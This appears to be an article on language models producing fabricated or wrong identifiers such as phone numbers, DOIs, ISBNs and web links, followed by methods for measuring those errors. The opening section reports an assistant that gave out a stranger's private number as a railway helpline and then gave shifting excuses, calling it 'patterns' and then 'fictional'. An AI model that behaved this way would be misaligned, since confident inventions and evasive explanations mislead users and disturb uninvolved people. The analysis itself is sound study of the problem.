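# Fabricated contact details and identifiers in language model output

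## What counts as a fabricated identifier

An identifier is a string of characters that refers to one particular person, place, page or record. Examples include phone numbers, street addresses, web links, the ISBN on the back of a book, the DOI (digital object identifier) that leads to a journal article, and the name programmers use to download a software package. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily write identifiers that are sometimes correctly formatted but wrong. A fabricated identifier is a wrong identifier that the model composed itself rather than copied from a source. Researchers usually treat these errors as a form of "hallucination", the general name for plausible falsehoods in a model's output.

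The definition is easy to state but can be hard to apply, as a British case from June 2025 illustrates. Barry Smethurst, whose morning train had not arrived, asked Meta's WhatsApp AI assistant for the helpline number of the operator, TransPennine Express. It gave him the number of James Gray, a property executive. Belanger (2025) recounts the exchange in *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man's number is a company*, an Ars Technica article that draws on the Guardian's original report. When Smethurst pressed for an explanation, the assistant first said the number came from "patterns", then that it was "fictional" and belonged to nobody. Meta's spokesperson told the Guardian that Gray's number was on his business website and shared its first five digits with the real helpline. The company added that it does not train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp.

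These accounts imply different errors. If the model learned Gray's number from his website during training, it recalled a real number and attached it to the wrong name. If it made up the digits after the fifth, it fabricated a number that happened to be Gray's. The assistant's own explanations do not settle which happened, because a model composes an explanation the same way it composes a number and keeps no record of where the digits came from. The number's presence on the website is better evidence. A made-up mobile number may well belong to somebody, but few private people publish theirs, so a match with a published number somewhat favours recall. The evidence is limited because a stranger whose number is online is also easier to trace, and matches with unlisted numbers probably go unreported. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025),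 a database entry with an AI-generated summary, classifies the event as a disclosure of personal data, which fits recall better than invention.

Gray told reporters that he had received no calls as a result. But a software developer in Israel started getting customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number, according to Gizmodo (2026), which cites an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review.

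### Why a guessed digit looks like a recalled one

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. At each step it takes everything written so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates a phone number the same way, one or a few digits at a time.

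Suppose each digit is one token and someone asks for a British plumber's mobile number. The model will almost certainly begin with 07, because all UK mobile numbers do. If it has memorised the plumber's number, meaning that its weights (the numerical values that training adjusts) hold it, almost all the probability at each later step falls on one digit. Otherwise, the probability may spread roughly evenly over all ten digits. The software still picks one, and the model predicts the next digit from the text so far, including that pick. In either case the reader sees eleven digits, but by default a chat window doesn't show their probabilities.

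*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the errors come from fitting a model to the statistics of language, whatever order it writes in, and notes that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The step-by-step procedure does explain why nothing marks the guessed digits as guesses. Printing the model's confidence beside each number might not identify them either. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, a model with limited memory does best to give some false items exactly the same confidence as true ones.

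### Fixed format, free part and check digit

How much of an identifier a model has to guess depends on how the identifier is built. The format fixes some characters, and others can be worked out from what the identifier refers to. The model must either have memorised the rest or look it up. Some identifiers also include a check digit, which anyone can compute from the other digits to catch most copying mistakes.

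A US phone number has ten digits. The first three are the area code, which usually depends on the place. For example, *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), a report from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, lists 406 as Montana's area code. The next three digits identify a block of 10,000 numbers within that area. A model that has seen many numbers from one town may well get these first six digits right. The last four can be any digits, and there is no check digit, so all 10,000 endings look equally plausible.

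An ISBN has thirteen digits. In 978-0-306-40615-7, the prefix 978 is common to most books, 0 stands for English-language publishing, 306 for the publisher and 40615 for the book. The final 7 is a check digit, calculated from the other twelve. If a model gets the prefix, language and publisher codes right, only the book's five digits remain to be filled in, which leaves 100,000 possibilities. If it makes up those five digits and picks the check digit at random, the ISBN will fail the check nine times in ten. An invented ISBN that passes may still not belong to any book.

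A web link has no check digit. It starts with fixed characters and a domain name, followed by a path that the site's owner chooses. Sometimes the whole path can be worked out from an article's details. The link to Belanger's Ars Technica article contains the section name, the year, the month and the full headline with hyphens between the words, so anyone who knows the headline and the date could write it without having seen it. The link to the Gizmodo article also contains words that describe its subject, but it ends with the number 2000758330, which can't be worked out from anything about the article.

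DOIs vary in the same way. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of chatbots in orthodontics by Allaf and Ozcan (2026), has a DOI that consists of the publisher's prefix, the journal's name, the volume, the issue and an article number. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), has a DOI with only a five-digit number after the prefix. Knowing the journal issue therefore helps a great deal in working out the orthodontic paper's DOI, but doesn't help with the other.

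### Where the string leads

Identifiers supplied by a model fall into five classes. A correct identifier belongs to the thing the user asked about. An unassigned identifier is well formed but belongs to nothing, like an unregistered DOI. A misassigned identifier exists but belongs to someone or something else, as Gray's number did. A stale identifier was once correct but no longer works. A planted identifier is a false one that someone published so that models would repeat it, such as a fraudster's number posted as a bank's helpline.

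Whether an identifier is fabricated depends on where it came from, but these classes describe what it points to, so they only partly indicate fabrication. A fabricated identifier is normally unassigned or misassigned. Stale and planted identifiers usually come from a source rather than being fabricated by the model, and the remedy is a better source. A misassigned identifier can be fabricated or taken from a source, which is why the WhatsApp case remains ambiguous.

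An identifier can also change class over time. Under FCC rules, a US carrier must keep a disconnected number out of use for at least 45 days, and may hold it for up to 90 days if it was residential or 365 days if it belonged to a business, before assigning it to a new customer. The number of a closed helpline on an old web page is therefore stale for some weeks or months, and may then belong to a stranger.

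Sorting real outputs into these classes is also difficult because a failed search does not prove that a cited work doesn't exist. Allaf and Ozcan looked up citations from five models in PubMed, the medical literature database, and in CrossRef, which registers DOIs. They recorded each citation as verified, non-retrievable, or, if the request had failed, not assessed. They do not equate "non-retrievable" with "fabricated", because preprints, books and minor journals can be missing from both databases. Of 500 responses, 449 contained a hallucination if every unverified citation counted as one, and 371 if only the non-retrievable citations did. The difference of 78 responses comes entirely from the choice of definition. The test questions were deliberately full of false premises, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often responses contain hallucinations in ordinary use.

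### Crowded ranges and the harm they cause

The FCC reports that customers were using 53.1% of the US phone numbers held by carriers at the end of 2024. The share was 79.7% for mobile carriers, 38.0% for the older local telephone companies, and 30.7% for internet telephony providers. These percentages are only a rough guide to how often an invented number reaches someone, because they leave out blocks that no carrier has received and because a model does not pick final digits evenly. No matching figure exists for Britain. Ofcom (2024), the UK regulator, allocates mobile numbers to providers in blocks of 100,000 and does not know how many of those numbers the providers issue.

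Gray's number shared its first five digits with the helpline's, and a million endings can follow those digits. If British mobile ranges were as full as American ones, about 800,000 of those numbers would belong to somebody, and one would be the helpline's.

An invented DOI can lead to a real article. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and tried to trace all 176 references. Thirty-five were to works that do not exist. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of these: 21 opened a real article on an unrelated subject and 12 were dead. This is a small sample from one model. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* reports an older count for ChatGPT-4, with 83 incorrect DOIs and 42 non-existent ones. The pattern is similar if "incorrect" there means that the DOI belongs to another work. A likely reason is that some publishers number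 their articles in sequence, so an invented number has a good chance of being taken.

Wrong phone numbers and wrong DOIs differ more in what they reach than in how often they reach something. A misassigned DOI opens a paper on the wrong subject, which the reader can see from the title, and the paper's author never hears of it. A misassigned phone number disturbs a third person, and a caller who expects a railway or a bank may read out a booking reference or account number before either of them notices the mistake. Unassigned identifiers do less damage, except where anyone can register the missing name, as with web domains and software packages.

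### Whether these errors are a category of their own

Identifiers merit separate treatment partly because a small error can defeat their purpose. A summary with one wrong detail can still be useful, but a phone number with one wrong digit is useless to the caller and a nuisance to whoever answers. Meta's remark about the five shared digits is therefore no defence, since a similar number in a heavily used range still belongs to a stranger. Some other identifiers are still partly useful when they contain an error. A link with the right domain and a wrong path at least identifies the right site, and an address with the wrong house number leads to the right street.

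Identifiers are also hard to infer from other information. Among the references to real works in the Linardon study, the DOI was wrong in 37.8% of cases, the year in 23.4%, the title in 15.6% and the author list in 14.9%, so the model often gave the right title with the wrong DOI. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which covers 2,736 references on orthopaedics, the gap between identifier and year errors was wider, with the PubMed serial number wrong in 37.28% of references and the year in 7.24%. But titles were wrong in 30.70%, which suggests that part of the problem is reproducing any long string exactly.

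Some identifiers are easy to check. Allaf and Ozcan looked up 143 DOIs in two free services and counted one as absent only if both returned a definite "not found". This check shows only that a DOI exists, and 21 of the 33 DOIs given for non-existent works in Linardon's study would have passed it, so the checker must also compare the title. Phone numbers are harder to check. Ofcom (2025) publishes weekly files that list each block of numbers as free or allocated, but it generally collects nothing on individual numbers, so the files can show that a number is impossible but can't confirm that it is the right one.

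Finally, people act on identifiers directly, by dialing the number or clicking the link, and the string itself contains nothing they can check against what they already know.

The objection is that this description fits arbitrary facts in general. Kalai and colleagues build their theory around facts with no learnable pattern. Their standard example is a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each right one. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Guo and Li list both phone numbers and biographical details as examples of "random facts". A birthday also shares most of the features supposedly peculiar to identifiers: a date one day off is wrong, nothing else about the person reveals it, and a civil register records it. The remaining difference is the number of wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday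 and 999,999 for an identifier with six free digits.

The objection is right about the cause, because the same theory explains why models invent phone numbers and why they invent birthdays. The distinction is still useful for measurement and engineering. An evaluator who has the right answers can score identifiers by exact match, without judges, and can count unassigned identifiers separately from misassigned ones, because the two kinds do different harm. A developer can use a program to find every phone number or DOI in an answer by its format and withhold it until a lookup confirms it. Dates also have recognizable formats, but the format doesn't show whether a date is a birthday, a deadline or the day of a battle.

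## Measuring how often phone numbers and addresses are wrong

A phone number is easy to score against a known correct answer. It is harder to decide which organisations to ask about, which numbers to accept as correct, and what denominator to use. Marketing companies have run several large tests of phone numbers and addresses, but their headline percentages often combine outcomes that a careful test would count separately.

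### Setting up a test

A tester first needs a list of organisations, preferably drawn at random from a directory, because the names that come to mind tend to be banks and airlines, whose numbers appear on thousands of web pages. Sorting the directory into bands, for instance by number of reviews, and drawing equally from each band shows how the error rate changes as organisations become more obscure. The list should also include a few organisations that have no public phone number and a few that do not exist, for which the correct reply contains no number.

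Numbers change, so the tester should compile the answer key on one date and question the models within a few days of it. The key should include every number that each organisation currently publishes, with its country and purpose. It should also include any former numbers the tester can find, because without them a stale number looks the same as an invented one. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that refer people to social services, allows only one right answer per case. This makes automatic scoring possible, but several services may suit the same person, and the listings behind the key may be out of date.

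Each question should name the organisation, its town and the purpose of the call. The tester should ask the same model each question with web search off and again with it on. Without search, the reply depends on what the model has memorised and how readily it guesses, while with search it depends mostly on which pages the system finds and whether it copies the number correctly. Many chatbots search for only some questions, so a single error rate for one of them mixes replies made with and without search.

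Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the tester should also repeat every question, say five times, each time in a new chat. Asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday only once would not have shown how much its answers varied. But five replies about one clinic often share the same error, so asking once about each of 500 organisations gives a more precise overall error rate than asking five times about each of 100. Even with 400 organisations in a band, chance can move an error rate near 50% by about five percentage points either way.

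Before comparing numbers, a program should remove spaces and punctuation, treat +44 as the British leading zero and convert any letters to digits. It can then mark each number as correct, stale if it matches a former number, or unmatched. A person has to sort the unmatched numbers into unassigned, misassigned and planted ones, preferably with a reverse directory, since calling them disturbs strangers. Abstentions need a separate count, ideally split into replies that a company has no phone line, which can be false, and replies that the model doesn't know the number, which give the user nothing false to act on.

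Suppose N questions produce C correct numbers, W wrong ones and A abstentions, so that C + W + A = N. The chance that a question gets a wrong number is W/N. Once the model has given a number, the chance that it is wrong is W/(C + W), which is the rate that matters to someone about to dial. Some testers instead report 1 − C/N, the share of questions without a correct number. This rate counts abstentions as errors, so a model that learned to decline instead of guessing wrongly would not improve on it.

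### What "36% wrong" is a percentage of

*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, covers 178 questions about brands, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", run on seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, and Google Search's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The systems gave a phone number 91% of the time. Seer looked for these numbers on the brands' own customer service pages, reported a 64% match and described the other 36% as wrong. The agency sells advice on how companies appear in chatbot answers, so an alarming result suits its business.

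The wording leaves open whether the 64% is a share of all replies or only of those that contained a number. The result changes with the answer:

| If the 64% is a share of | Replies with a matching number | Replies with a number that doesn't match | Replies with no number | Mismatches among numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all replies | 64% | 27% | 9% | 30% |
| replies with a number | 58% | 33% | 9% | 36% |

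If the headline 36% counts the 9% of replies without a number as errors, only about 30% of the numbers given failed to match. If it excludes those replies, 36% of the numbers given failed to match, and a person who asks a chatbot for a number has a 33% chance of getting a mismatch.

Seer's results for individual systems range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the overall 64% must use a different base or a different measure. Dividing 64 by 91 gives 70%, which falls within the range, but an average that low would require almost every other system to have done about as badly as ChatGPT. A different measure is at least as likely. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is probably real whichever measure Seer used, because with roughly 170 numbers from ChatGPT, chance would move its score by only about seven points either way.

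Seer Interactive describes three types of reply that gave no number. The system said it lacked current contact information, sent the user to the brand's website, or said the company offers no phone support. Some replies of the third type may have been right, because some companies don't offer phone support.

A much smaller trial in the same article clearly shows the effect of the denominator. Wil Reynolds, the agency's chief executive, asked six systems for Seer's contact details. Four gave a phone number, and one was right. The error rate is 83% if it counts the systems that failed to supply the right number (five of six), 50% if it counts the systems that supplied a wrong one (three of six), and 75% if it counts the wrong numbers among those supplied (three of four).

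### Whether a mismatch is an error

A number that is missing from one web page may still reach the right company. Seer Interactive gives the example of the hotel group IHG. A Google AI Overview showed one toll-free number, a chatbot might give a different one from the complaints site Pissed Consumer, and IHG's own website lists several, by country. Seer accepts that all of them may reach IHG. The share of numbers that fail to reach the company is therefore probably lower than both 30% and 36%.

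The agency also checked the numbers in two other ways. Only 27% matched the brand's Google Business Profile, the listing that a business maintains for Google's search and maps. But when a reply cited a web page, the number appeared on that page 93% of the time. This second check is the study's best evidence on fabrication because it tests whether a number matches its cited source rather than whether it is correct. If the replies with citations are typical, the systems made up or garbled at most about 7% of their numbers, while around 30% failed to match the service page. Most of the mismatched numbers must then have come from the web. Third-party sites accounted for 59% of the citations, and the most common was GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers.

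Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* checks chatbot answers against Google Business Profile alone. Insites, which sells audits of how chatbots describe a business, asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about 10,000 local businesses in the United States. ChatGPT identified 93.59% of them, and its phone number differed from the profile for 30.09% of those. Perplexity identified 93.15%, and its number differed for 38.81% of those. The mismatches amount to 28% and 36% of all 10,000 businesses. The phone number was by far the most common error, while the business name was wrong in 6.38% of ChatGPT's results and 5.18% of Perplexity's.

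Insites concedes that its figures for wrong phone numbers are probably too high. Some businesses use call-tracking numbers, which forward to the real line and show the owner which advertisement led to the call. These numbers work but count as errors because they don't match the business's profile. Other owners leave an old number on their profile, so a correct reply counts as an error.

By the same measure, chatbots' phone numbers matched the business's profile 27% of the time for national brands and about 60% to 70% of the time for local businesses. A local business such as a plumber usually has only one number, which is the one on its profile. Large brands such as airlines have many, and Seer Interactive suspects that their profiles tend to show a corporate line where the chatbots gave the customer service number. The gap therefore doesn't show that chatbots are more accurate about local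 businesses.

The answer key can also favour one of the systems in the test. SOCi's *The 2026 Local Visibility Index* (2026), from another marketing company, rates business profile information as 68.3% accurate on ChatGPT, 68.0% on Perplexity and 100% on Gemini. SOCi took its correct answers from Google Maps, which Gemini also draws on, as SOCi acknowledges in a note beside the figures. Gemini could therefore repeat an outdated listing and still score 100%. Testing more locations doesn't fix this problem, even with the nearly 350,000 reported in Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is up to 30x harder than ranking in Google*. The percentages cover the profile as a whole, so they don't give an error rate for phone numbers.

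### Street addresses, and small firms against large ones

The best figures for street addresses come from Searchable, which sells services to companies that want to appear in chatbot answers. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity more than 72,000 questions about British high street shops and compared the answers with the shops' verified details. 365 Retail's *Nearly Two-Thirds of UK High Street Retailers Suffer from AI Chatbot Inaccuracies* reports that one answer in 16 was false. Answers about locations were worse, with one in ten giving the wrong postcode even though the questions named the town or city. Across all types of question, Perplexity was wrong 10% of the time, Gemini 5% and ChatGPT 4%.

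Searchable also measured how far off the wrong locations were, which few tests do. The median wrong location was more than a kilometre from the real shop, and 15% were at least 20 miles away. Getting the last two letters of a British postcode wrong usually gives a location within a few streets of the right one, so many of these errors must have another cause. The chatbot may have given a different branch, the shop's former premises or a business with a similar name. Anyone repeating the test should record which, to distinguish stale addresses, such as former premises, from misassigned ones, such as another branch's address.

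The "nearly two-thirds" in the headline has yet another base. It is the share of retailers about which the chatbots gave at least one false answer, so it rises with the number of questions asked about each retailer. At a rate of one false answer in 16, asking 16 unrelated questions about each retailer would produce 64%.

In practice, the errors are concentrated on particular firms. McKaye's *The AI accountability gap nobody is auditing for* reports that a separate test by Searchable in London covered 165 businesses with 13,365 questions, or 81 per business. According to IT Brief UK, chatbots made up information in 5% of answers about small and medium-sized firms and 2% of answers about large ones. If the false answers had been spread at random, about 98% of the smaller firms would have had at least one, but only half did. This gives a tester with a fixed budget a further reason to cover more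 organisations before adding questions about each.

The London results also give the most direct comparison of small and large organisations. Chatbots gave false or missing facts for 11% of questions about smaller firms and 7% of questions about large companies. They confused the firm with another in 4% of cases for smaller firms and 0.7% for large ones. Phone numbers were among the five weakest fields, along with company size, website, founding year and services, but the published rates for smaller and large firms combine all the fields.

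Chris Donnelly, Searchable's co-founder, attributes the gap to the number of web pages that mention a company, since a small shop may have only its own website and a Google listing. This is plausible, but it fits phone numbers less well, because additional pages about a large company can list old numbers as well as the right one.

Differences between places are harder to interpret. Business Up North reported that one in 14 postcodes was wrong in the Leeds part of the retail test, compared with one in 10 nationally. The lower rate could reflect the mix of chains and independent shops in Leeds as easily as anything else about the city.

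### Helplines and the caller's country

Several studies of mental health conversations record whether a chatbot offers a helpline but not whether the number is right. For *The Goldilocks Zone*, published in January 2025, researchers gave each of five tools 30 queries about suicide. Of the 150 replies, 36 contained a crisis line's number. Gemini gave 29 of these and Copilot seven, while ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an institutional version of GPT-4 gave none. Because the last three gave no numbers, their error rate can't be calculated, and a table that listed them as "0% wrong" would wrongly suggest that they had given correct ones.

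Whether a model refers someone to a helpline also depends on the rest of the conversation. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 840 short statements describing symptoms of depression and anxiety, or their absence, and counted referrals to helplines and professionals. Telling the model to play a fictional character substantially reduced the referrals. A test of helpline numbers that uses only plain requests will therefore miss conversations in which the user needs a number and doesn't get one.

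In a paper published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski checked the emergency numbers that chatbots gave. They sent 29 chatbots, 24 intended for mental health care and five general-purpose, a series of messages expressing increasing suicidal risk. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Most of the chatbots gave American numbers. Even after the researchers supplied a location, only just over half of the apps gave the right emergency number, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*.

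American hotline numbers are real, so most of these errors are not fabrications. The messages did not at first mention a country, and the chatbots defaulted to one. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the tester's location, so the same replies would have scored far better in Boston than in Wroclaw. A test of helplines should cover several countries and report separate results for replies given before and after the user names a country.

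Scoring is also difficult when a service has changed its number. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that in a study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, ChatGPT consistently gave an older hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line. To score such a reply, someone has to call the older number and check whether it still forwards callers to the service. If it does, the reply is merely dated; otherwise the number is stale, which is a serious failure for a crisis line.

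### Clinics, social services and government offices

Tests of medical recommendations have mostly checked doctors' names rather than their contact details. *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard by asking for four good ophthalmologists in each of the 20 most populous US cities. Many of the doctors they recommended practised in another specialty or another place. *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons* reports that chatbots also recommended surgeons who did not exist. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do much better, but a tester still needs to check first that the doctor exists. A clinic's phone number can match the answer key and still be useless because the surgeon has never worked there.

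*PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how often contact details are wrong. The team built an assistant for a mental health organisation in New Jersey and compared it with plain GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. An annotator checked whether each recommended service came with a correct address, phone number and website. This was true of 56% of the plain model's recommendations and 100% of those from the assistant, which drew on a database of more than 1,300 vetted services. The other 44% may include both missing and wrong details, and the comparison rests on two scenarios and one annotator, so it is only a rough indication that an unaided model often leaves people without a usable contact.

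The nearest recent evidence for government concerns elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on tests that the Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit. In October 2026, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The testers also counted the answers that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, and these came to 5.9%. A test of phone numbers could similarly count numbers for the wrong office, which may make a caller miss an appointment, separately from numbers for the wrong desk in the right office, where the caller only needs to be transferred.

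Britain's Open Data Institute tested popular models with more than 22,000 prompts about public services, such as how to apply for universal credit, and concluded that their answers are unreliable, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. But rules and deadlines are a different kind of fact from a tax office's phone number, and there is still no good measurement of how often models get government phone numbers and addresses wrong.

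Email addresses need a separate test. Seer Interactive and Insites did not score them, and Mo and colleagues checked only street addresses, phone numbers and websites. The error rate for phone numbers is a poor substitute, because many organisations build staff email addresses from a person's name. A model that knows the pattern and the domain can produce a correct address it has never seen. The tester should also score a simple program that applies the organisation's usual pattern to every name. If the model does no better than the program, its score is evidence of good guessing but only weak evidence of memorisation.

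Another gap is that none of these business tests compares replies about the same organisation in two languages. A tester could do this with little effort by asking about the same hundred Polish clinics in Polish and in English, then checking both sets of replies against one answer key. Any consistent difference would come from the language of the question and not from the choice of clinics.

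## Measuring invented links and telling them from dead ones

Links are easier to test than phone numbers because a program can open thousands of them without disturbing anybody. But when no page loads, the error message is usually the same whether the model invented the link or a real page has disappeared.

In 2024, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked ChatGPT for links to well-known investigations. The chatbot invented links to at least ten publications that had licensed their articles to its maker, OpenAI. Its link to an investigation in The Atlantic had the right section, year and month and some plausible headline words, but ended in the number 675324. The real link to one of the articles in that investigation ended in 675363. OpenAI replied that it had not yet launched the citation features it had promised to publishers. Web search has since become a standard part of chatbots,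 so newer studies measure how often links still fail when a system can look them up.

### Live, stale or hallucinated

The most detailed method comes from Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Their program extracts each link and sends the website a HEAD request, which retrieves a page's status without its content. If the site rejects the HEAD request, the program requests the whole page. A link that leads to a working page counts as live.

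Websites return an error code when a request fails. A 404 means the page doesn't exist, and a 403 means the site refuses access. Rao and colleagues call a link "non-resolving" if it returns any error code other than 403, fails to connect or times out. They exempt 403 because academic publishers in particular often block programs while letting human readers in.

For each link that doesn't resolve, the program then checks whether the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, has a copy from any date. If there is a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. If there isn't, Rao and colleagues class the link as hallucinated.

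They applied this method to saved answers from ten systems to DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English:

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
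| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

In the published summary of these results, 3% to 13% of links were hallucinated and 5% to 18% were non-resolving. These ranges leave out 13 other systems in the same data. Rao and colleagues excluded three of them because every link was classified as hallucinated, which suggested to them that the systems had not really searched the web. The ranges therefore describe systems that appeared to be searching.

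Two of the ten systems are deep research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. Across both agents, 10.7% of links were hallucinated, against 4.8% for the eight systems that search once and answer. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of their links. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than the average for the simpler systems. Two agents that differ this much are weak evidence that longer research produces more invention in general, though Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several pages it has read.

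The rate for Gemini's agent is also less certain than its published margin of error implies. That margin, about 0.6 percentage points either way, would be right if the 11,309 links failed independently. But the agent produced about 113 links per report, and links in the same report can fail together, for instance when many point to the same site.

### What the 168,021 links measure

Rao and colleagues ran a second test on ExpertQA, a collection of questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Three models returned 168,021 links, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

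These figures are a poor measure of invention because the program took the links for this test from the search tool's records. These records include pages the search engine returned, whether or not the model cited them. If one of those pages has since gone offline, its link is dead, but the model did not invent it. The differences between fields probably reflect how often websites in each field move or delete pages. Medical organisations, for example, frequently replace their guidelines.

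GPT-5.1's non-resolving rate also depends on how Reddit links are counted, because Reddit limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues opened some of the model's 15,273 Reddit links by hand, then counted all of them as live. Without those links, the rate would be 10.4%.

### Why zero stale links is suspicious

Four of the OpenAI systems in the DRBench test had no stale links, meaning that none of their failed links had an archived copy. This suggests that the models wrote the failed links themselves instead of copying them from search results. Search engines list some pages that have disappeared since the engine last visited them, so a system that copies its links from search results will occasionally pass on a dead page, and the archive will hold copies of some of those pages.

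Chance is an unlikely explanation. The four systems produced 1,421 links in total, and about 109 failed. Even at 0.8%, the lowest stale rate among the other systems, about 11 of the 1,421 should have been stale.

The systems could have searched and still made up some of their links. According to OpenAI's documentation, models with web search in its Chat Completions interface always search before they reply, and the citations they add by default are links found in the results. The two "search preview" systems appear to be earlier models of this kind. But Rao and colleagues collected every link in the text, including any that the model wrote outside those citations. In 2024, Nieman Lab noticed that the links ChatGPT put in parentheses as citations were much more accurate than the links elsewhere in its replies.

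Another possible explanation is a fault in the lookup. ChatGPT adds tracking tags to some links, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT adds UTM parameters to more links for better analytics tracking* describes. These are a few extra characters that show a website where its visitors came from. If the four systems' links carried such tags and the program didn't remove them, the lookup might have found no match for a page the archive held. A tester can rule this out by removing the tags first.

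### Real pages that look invented

The method Rao and colleagues use to estimate hallucination rates makes errors in both directions, and nobody has measured all of them. The evidence therefore doesn't support their claim that the rates are conservative lower bounds.

Automated checks can miss invented links. The invented Atlantic link didn't produce an error because the site redirected it to another technology story from the same month, so a program that follows redirects would have counted it as live. Other sites show a "page not found" message but send the code for success. The 403s may also include invented links to academic publishers. Rao and colleagues reopened 383 of the links that had returned 403s in a real browser and concluded that 99.7% were not dead. However, 83.8% still led to a paywall or a block, which shows that the site was working but not that the page existed.

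Other errors make real pages look invented. The archive has missed many pages, and a dead page that it never saved is indistinguishable from one that never existed. According to the Internet Archive's documentation, its lookup service gives the same empty reply when a page is "not archived or currently not accessible", so a temporary fault can also make a real page look invented. Tests can misclassify live pages too. The DRBench test counted timeouts and most error codes as failures, but when Rao and colleagues reopened a sample of links that had failed to connect in the other test, about half were working or merely blocked. The checking tool they later released, described on PyPI's *urlhealth* page, uses a more cautious method. It checks the archive only after a 404 and marks other errors as unknown.

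A later study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), can be used to estimate how large the archive's gaps are. It collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts. The records include the links the search tool returned and those the assistant cited. Among the links that ChatGPT cited from its search results, 5,756 no longer led to a page. The archive had copies of 2,566 of these, which the study labelled dead, but no copies of the other 3,190, which it labelled hallucinated.

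A search engine had returned all of these links, so most of them must once have led to real pages. The archive test therefore mislabeled perhaps 55% of the pages that had disappeared. A few links may be exceptions, because search engines can pick up invented addresses from websites that publish AI-written text.

If the archive missed pages at the same rate in the DRBench test, there would be about 1.2 mislabelled links for every stale one. Mislabelled links would then make up about half of the 13.3% classed as hallucinated for Gemini's agent, and all of those for OpenAI's agent and the two Claude systems. The correction is rough, and it is too large for those last three systems because it predicts more mislabelled links than the test classed as hallucinated. It would cut the rates for the two simpler Gemini systems by roughly a quarter and would not change the rates for the four systems with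 no stale links. The low end of the 3% to 13% range may therefore consist largely of links to real pages that the archive never saved.

Anyone repeating the test can measure this error by running the archive lookup on a few hundred dead links that are known to have worked, such as those in old newspaper articles. The share without an archived copy shows how often the method would misclassify a real page as invented.

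### Models released in 2026

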